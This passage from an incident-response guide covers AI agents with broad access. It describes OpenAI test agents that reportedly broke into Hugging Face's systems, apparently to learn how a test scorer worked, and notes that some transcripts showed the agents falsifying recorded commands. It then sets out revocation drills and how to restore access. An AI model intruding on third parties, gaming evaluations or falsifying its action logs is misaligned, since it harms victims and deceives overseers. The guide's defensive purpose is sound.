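A few people can sort out 11 unmatched entries by hand, but Hugging Face had far more to examine after the agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, refers to more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

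While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. They worked out which commands and test submissions these logs described, then looked for matching entries in Hugging Face's own platform logs, including those from its API and its dataset-processing machines. The method resembles steps 2 to 4 above, except that a company running its own agent should already have the action log.

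Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the action log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real effects from decoys. It reports that this took hours instead of days. The agents used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Staff had first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face recommends that companies have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps any credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

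Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Forlini also quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the report, as saying that every destructive cloud request was a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. A reviewer who counted each deletion request as a deletion would have overstated the damage.

Parts of the account changed later:

- On 29 July, Hugging Face amended its report to make clear that the intruders hadn't compromised the infrastructure of Modal Labs, a hosting company. They had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers ran there.
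- Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" and infers that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August by an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700. They seemed to be mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked.

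METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face acknowledged that it had to infer motive from actions. A company comparing logs after an incident will usually have to do the same, so it should expect to be more confident about what changed than about why.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, gives the total as 17,613 actions, but this counts only those that staff could recover. They decoded most, but not all, of the material that the agents had encrypted. The published versions leave out credentials and internal server names, so outsiders can't repeat the matching.

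METR had similar difficulties with OpenAI's records. Its data missed a small part of the agents' activity, and its staff relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The figure covers only OpenAI's transcripts, not the logs that Hugging Face recovered, but it is a good reason to compare any agent's action log with records the agent can't access.

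Some of the most useful matches involved credentials rather than individual events. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Outside researchers found further evidence in a public repository that had automatically saved some of the agents' material. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes how they also found exposed keys that anyone could still download, and worked with Hugging Face to get them removed.

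### Requests with unknown outcomes

A request that times out may still have taken effect at the vendor. In the constructed example, the agent asked to move an employee to another project and got no reply. The audit log has no entry for the move and the employee is still in the old project, but the responders wait until the log's usual delay has passed before they record "no change", because another entry from the same morning arrived late.

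*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes three abilities that a service may offer for such cases.

| Ability of the service | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a request's status | Settles whether the change happened | Nothing, if the report is accurate |
| Recognising duplicates | Lets a program repeat a request without making the change twice | Whether the original request succeeded |
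| Cancelling a submitted request | Can prevent a change that is still pending | A change that the service has already made |

Recognising duplicate requests is valuable in everyday work but less so during a withdrawal, because the responders usually don't want the change and have no reason to send the request again.

An agent can make the comparison harder by improvising after a timeout. According to the paper, it may change the arguments, split the request or use a different tool, so the new attempt no longer has the old identifier. In a hypothetical case, an agent requests a service account called "reports", gets no reply, and then successfully creates "reports-2". The action log shows one new account, but the vendor has two because the first request also succeeded. Reviewers should therefore check all objects of the same type created shortly after a timeout, including those with slightly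 different names.

If a request to create a key times out, the key may exist even though the runtime never received its secret value, and a gateway in between may have logged the reply. The responders should look for the key in the vendor's list and delete it.

Sometimes neither the vendor nor the current settings can show whether a request was carried out, for example if the request was to send a notice to an outside address. The result is then "cannot be determined". The paper recommends keeping a record of the request, its authorization and its unknown outcome. For planning, responders can assume whichever outcome would require more work, and warn the people who may have received the notice.

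### Repairing the changes

Many of the agent's changes will be work that the company asked for, and those can stay. Responders can undo each unwanted change, compensate for it with a new action that reduces the harm, or record it as irreversible.

| Unwanted change | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A reader became an owner | Undo: change the role back | Anything the person did as an owner |
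| An invitation went to the wrong address | Undo: delete it before anyone accepts | The recipient knows about it |
| The agent deleted a user | Compensate: invite the person again and restore the role from the baseline | A new user record, without the old one's history |
| A webhook sent staff details to an outside address | Compensate: delete the webhook and inform the staff | The recipient still has the details |
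| The agent deleted data through OpenAI's Admin API | Record as irreversible | The loss, unless the company has its own copy |

OpenAI keeps deleted data internally for up to 30 days, but customers can't recover it. OpenAI also removes deleted items from its internal search and retrieval indexes. The baseline can't be used to restore the data either, because it contains only settings. A responder should therefore save a suspicious key's record before deleting the key, as long as this takes only a few seconds.

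Responders first repair changes that give someone access, then those that stop people from working. They should note the time of each repair, because repairs create audit entries that they will have to explain in the next comparison.

Restoring a vendor account to its full baseline can undo legitimate changes, because other people have kept changing the account since the baseline. In the constructed example, a full restore at 13:00 would remove new colleagues whom the agent had correctly invited, and would give the AWS role back the permissions that responders took away at 10:40. A full rebuild works for a machine that staff can re-create from a clean copy, and Hugging Face rebuilt its affected machines after removing the intruders from its systems.

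A safer method compares three values for each setting: the baseline, the value the agent left and the current value. If the current value is still the agent's, the responder can restore the baseline. If it matches the baseline, someone has already repaired it. If it matches neither, someone has changed it since the agent did, and the responder should ask that person before changing it again.

| Setting in the constructed example | Baseline, 09:50 | After the agent | At 13:00 | Action |
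|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee's role | Reader | Owner | Owner | Change back to reader |
| Second employee's group | Sales | Support | Sales | None; a colleague has already corrected it |
| Third employee's account | Reader | Owner | Removed by HR at 11:10 | Leave it removed; the person has left the company |

A full restore would have let the third employee back in.

The incident record should list each change that nobody can repair, with the object, the time and the reason. Otherwise, someone may notice the difference months later and investigate it again. The company needs to save a new baseline, but only after it has finished the repairs and settled every unexplained item. If the responders in the constructed example had saved one at 12:25, it would have included the unknown API key, and every later comparison would have treated that key as normal.

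## Running the drill, scoring it and restoring access

The responders in the constructed example took 130 minutes to revoke an API key they hadn't known about. A drill can reveal a delay like this while risking only keys the company planted for it.

### Official guidance and practitioners' advice

The most detailed official guidance on exercises is 20 years old. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to plan, run and evaluate exercises for any IT emergency plan. NIST's current guidance on incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), still refers readers to the 2006 guide for the types of exercise. Neither document has a procedure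 for AI agents, so a company has to adapt them.

NIST and two other US agencies published a newer guide that covers agents in October 2026, but it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article's writer, a security company executive, objects that the guide's monitoring advice leaves out identities, app grants and API tokens. A revocation drill deals mostly with these.

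Practitioners' advice is more specific to agents, but has less official standing. SANS, which trains security staff, published nine readiness questions after an agent incident in July 2026, on a page that also advertises its courses. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends being able to revoke an agent's access to one service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application, and practising this beforehand. Four Deloitte consultants wrote the article, and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, published it.

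### Three forms of drill

A company can discuss a revocation, carry one out in a test account or revoke a real production credential. NIST's closest terms for these are tabletop exercise, functional exercise and test, respectively. The times in the table come from Grance and colleagues, who wrote for federal agencies. A small company with one agent can probably plan any of the three in a few weeks.

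| Form | What it can reveal | What it misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Unclear roles, missing deputies, steps in the wrong order | Propagation delays, unlisted keys, commands that fail | 2 to 8 hours, after at least a month of planning |
| Technical exercise in a test account | Whether each step works, how long it takes, whether responders find planted changes | Programs that depend on the production key, and unlisted copies of it | Several hours to several days, after three to six months of planning |
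| Live revocation of a production credential | Real dependencies and delays | How responders deal with harmful changes, which are too dangerous to plant | About a month of planning for one credential, and possibly an outage |

A discussion exercise is the easiest way to find out whether only one person can revoke a key. SANS asks whether companies have held an exercise in which two or more serious incidents happen in the same week. Testing a revocation plan against that scenario would show whether the incidents need the same security lead.

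The test account for a technical exercise should have the same vendor plan and log settings as the production account, because audit coverage can depend on both. It also needs its own credentials, with no access to production.

A live revocation can cause real damage, but a company can limit it in several ways:

- Start with a credential that can only read unimportant data.
- Choose a day when the key is due for rotation anyway. Grance and colleagues recommend combining tests with routine work, which is more efficient and less disruptive.
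- Create the replacement beforehand and keep it out of the agent's reach. Ending the drill early won't bring back a deleted key.
- Avoid busy periods, and warn the people whose work might stop as well as those taking part.

SANS also asks how long it would take to rotate every credential, and when the company last did so. Revoking one key at each scheduled rotation eventually tests every key with little risk, but it doesn't show how long a full rotation would take when the same few people have to replace 50 keys in a day.

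Discussion should come first, because otherwise a team could spend days on a technical exercise before learning that nobody has the right to delete the key. The technical exercise comes next and is the most useful form for agents, since it can include queued jobs and hidden changes. Live revocations can then check what the test account leaves out.

### Designing the scenario

In the constructed example, the company holds a technical exercise three weeks after the incident, before restoring the agent's access. The company uses test accounts at OpenAI, AWS and Google.

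A script plays the agent because, as Meghnagi and colleagues note, an AI system may not repeat its behaviour even with the same input. With a script, the company knows exactly what changed and can compare one drill with the next. A separate exercise can use real agents to check how they react. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a "stand-down drill" and argues that it must include agents working as a team.

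The exercise needs four roles:

- The director decides when the drill starts and ends.
- The controller runs the script, sends messages to the responders and keeps a confidential list of everything planted.
- The data collector writes down what the responders do and when.
- The responders are the people who would handle a real incident: here, the operator, the security lead and the AWS administrator on call.

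One person can be both director and controller, but anyone who knows the planted difficulties shouldn't be a responder.

The clock starts when the controller sends an alert through the company's normal channel, marked as a drill and reporting unexpected invitations. Starting the clock then means the measured time includes any delay in noticing the alert. According to SANS, the alerts in the July incident had too low a severity and came at a weekend, so nobody on call was paged. A later drill could start with a low-severity alert on a Saturday.

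The director ends the drill if any of these happens:

1. A real incident needs the responders.
2. A drill request reaches a production account.
3. A system outside the drill stops working.
4. Five hours have passed.

Grance and colleagues recommend that any member of the team running a live test be able to end it immediately if safety or data is at risk. The same rule is sensible for revocation drills. Whenever the drill ends, the controller revokes every planted credential that is still active.

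The scenario itself can be short, since participants tend to pick apart a long one instead of practising. The difficulties come from what the controller has planted:

| Planted difficulty | How the controller sets it up | What responders should do |
|---|---|---|
| An absent key owner | The person who normally manages the Google key doesn't answer calls | Find the deputy in the inventory |
| A queued job | A job due at minute 11 will send a harmless request with the Google key | Freeze the queue before then |
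| An unlisted copy of a key | Another server has the same Google key and uses it every minute | Keep testing until Google refuses the key, then find the copy |
| A change missing from the action log | The script uses the Admin key to create an ordinary OpenAI API key, and the controller removes the log entry | Compare the vendor's list of keys with the baseline |

The controller also sends one harmless request a minute with the new OpenAI key. Without these requests, nobody would know exactly how long the key had worked.

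### Measures and pass criteria

The drill should measure how long it takes to stop an agent, even if IT leaders are confident they can do it. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident they could find and remove a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much it had affected.

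All four times below start at the start signal.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to the stop order | Until someone with the authority to do so orders all the agent's work to stop |
| Time to the last accepted request | Until a vendor carries out the final request under the withdrawn authority, with any credential |
| Time to completed rotation | Until every exposed credential has a replacement or needs none, the old ones no longer work and dependent systems run again |
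| Time to a fully explained set of changes | Until responders can say who or what made each vendor-side change, and why |
| Share of credentials tested | Credentials that have been through a refusal test, divided by all credentials on the controller's list |
| Unexplained changes | The number left when the drill ends |

Help Net Security's article on retired agents suggests recording when someone disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the second time is later, some of the agent's access still worked after its identity was disabled. A company that records only the first time can report a fast revocation while a forgotten key still works.

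The denominator for the share of credentials tested must be the number on the controller's list. If responders test the three keys they know about but the controller planted a fourth, they will report 100% when the real share is 75%.

For the last accepted request, the slowest credential decides the result:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Here t₁ is the minute when a vendor last accepted the first credential, and so on for all n credentials. An average can hide a serious failure. If vendors last accept four credentials at minutes 4, 5, 21 and 245, the average is about 69 minutes. Adding 16 credentials that all stopped working at minute 5 would lower the average to about 18 minutes, although one credential would still have worked for more than four hours.

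Meghnagi and colleagues recommend reporting average containment times to the board. An average is reasonable for showing a trend over several drills, but the board should also see the longest time, and a drill shouldn't pass on the basis of an average time.

The company should set its pass criteria before the drill, or it may be tempted to choose limits that fit the result. In the constructed example, the last accepted request must fall within 45 minutes, which allows 15 minutes to disable the credentials and 30 for a deleted Google key to stop working. The drill passes only if it meets every criterion, and "cannot be determined" doesn't count as a pass.

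The data collector should also check whether responders save the evidence they will need. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds:

- the prompt and its context
- the agent's tools
- the action log
- the record of who gave the agent authority
- its outputs and where they went
- its configuration

### The constructed drill, minute by minute

| Minute | Event in the constructed drill |
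|---|---|
| 0 | The controller sends the alert. |
| 2 | The operator orders the stop. |
| 5 | The responders have disabled all the keys and sessions they know about. The deputy deleted the Google key. |
| 11 | The queued job sends its request with the Google key, and Google accepts it. |
| 21 | Google accepts the key for the last time, from the unlisted copy. |
| 90 | The responders finish rotation. |
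| 240 | They find an OpenAI API key that isn't in the baseline. |
| 245 | They revoke it, and OpenAI refuses the controller's next request. |
| 300 | The director ends the drill. |

The responders disabled the known credentials in much less than the 32 minutes it took during the incident. But nobody had frozen the queue, so the job could still use the Google key until its revocation propagated.

| Measure | Pass criterion | Result | Verdict |
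|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | By minute 5 | Minute 2 | Pass |
| Last action by a queued job | By minute 10 | Minute 11 | Fail |
| Last accepted request | By minute 45 | Minute 245 | Fail |
| Completed rotation | By minute 120 | Minute 90 | Pass |
| Fully explained changes | By minute 240 | Not reached | Fail |
| Credentials tested | All 4 | 4 of 4 | Pass |
| Unexplained changes | None | 1 | Fail |

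At minute 90, the responders could easily have believed they had finished. Vendors refused all three known credentials, every system that needed a new key had one, and the last accepted request the responders knew of was at minute 21.

The agent's authority lasted until minute 245 because the unexplained key was a separate credential, which the script had created with the Admin key before the drill began. Deleting the Admin key didn't disable the new key, and neither did stopping the script, since anyone with a copy of the key could still use it. Rotation missed it because it replaced only the credentials on the responders' list. OpenAI therefore kept accepting the controller's requests until someone revoked the key itself.

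If nobody had used the key, the last accepted request would have been at minute 21 and the drill would have met that criterion by luck, even though the key would have been just as available to an attacker.

Most of the delay occurred because the responders matched the two logs entry by entry before comparing OpenAI's current list of keys with the baseline. The comparison took a few minutes and could have started at minute 6. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for signs of continued access can let an incident go on indefinitely without the organisation's knowledge. The company now makes this comparison immediately after disabling the known credentials, and includes every type of key.

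The responders found the key but couldn't say who had created it or why, so it still counted as unexplained when the drill ended. The controller explained this in the discussion afterwards. Grance and colleagues recommend holding this discussion immediately and then writing a report with recommendations. If a live test reveals a critical weakness, they advise telling management at once instead of waiting for the report.

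### Giving the agent access again

After a real withdrawal, the business may want its agent back before the investigation ends. In official guidance, Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root causes of an incident before returning restored systems to production. Four conditions are sensible for restoring an administrative agent's access.

The agent returns with a new account and new credentials, and the old ones stay disabled. Any later request under the old identity shows that responders missed a copy or a queued job. If the agent kept its old identity, such a request would look like ordinary work.

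IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes a consultant who advises deactivating an agent without fully removing it, so the company can bring it back quickly. This works for the agent's prompts and settings, once someone has checked them, but not for secrets the agent may have exposed.

**Narrower permissions.** The same consultant recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it. The audit is also useful for an agent that is coming back, because it shows which permissions the agent has used. The company can remove the others, though a 60-day audit may miss a quarterly task. The right to create credentials deserves the most scrutiny, because it makes the next revocation much harder.

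The company has to fix whatever led it to withdraw access and whatever slowed the withdrawal. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend repeating a standard set of tests after each fix, to check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else.

As with refusal tests, a few successes are weak evidence. An agent that still makes the same mistake in 10% of runs has about a 35% chance of ten clean runs in a row, assuming the runs are independent. Removing a permission is easier to check, because a tester can attempt the forbidden action and see whether the vendor refuses it.

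One named approver decides whether to restore the agent's access and signs a record of its permissions, the fixes and the next review date. The approver shouldn't be the person who most needs the agent's work. An unexplained key, user or permission should be enough reason to refuse.

The company in the constructed example applies the conditions like this:

| Condition | In the constructed example |
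|---|---|
| New identity | The agent gets its own Admin key and AWS role, which no other program uses. |
| Narrower permissions | The key can manage users and invitations but can't create keys or service accounts. A gateway blocks invitations with the owner role. |
| Fixed cause | The key is in the gateway, where the agent can't read it. The queue program no longer runs jobs early when the agent goes silent. |
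| Named approver | The security lead will approve the agent's return only after the responders pass a second drill. |

The agent can then return in stages, for instance with read-only access for the first week. Nelson and colleagues also recommend monitoring restored systems to check that the restoration was adequate.

### When to repeat the drill

Grance and colleagues recommend repeating exercises periodically and after organisational changes or updates to the plan. They cite a NIST rule that requires US federal agencies to exercise or test their incident response at least once a year. Once a year is a reasonable minimum for other organisations, but agents and their tools can change much faster.

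| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent gets access to a new vendor | A technical exercise at that vendor |
| The agent gains the right to create users, keys or roles | A full technical exercise with a planted credential |
| The company changes the agent's runtime, queue or sub-agents | The stopping procedure, with a job waiting in the queue |
| Someone who can revoke a key leaves or changes roles | A discussion exercise, and the revocation of a test key by the new person |
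| A vendor changes how its keys or audit logs work | The refusal test or the planted-change test |
| A real incident occurs, or a drill fails | The parts that failed, then a full drill |

A new model also justifies a drill with real agents, even if its permissions stay the same, because it may react differently when a vendor refuses a request.

In the second drill of the constructed example, the controller should plant different surprises. If the controller plants another OpenAI API key, the responders may find it only because they remember the first one. A new webhook or an outside user with the owner role would better test whether they now check every kind of change.
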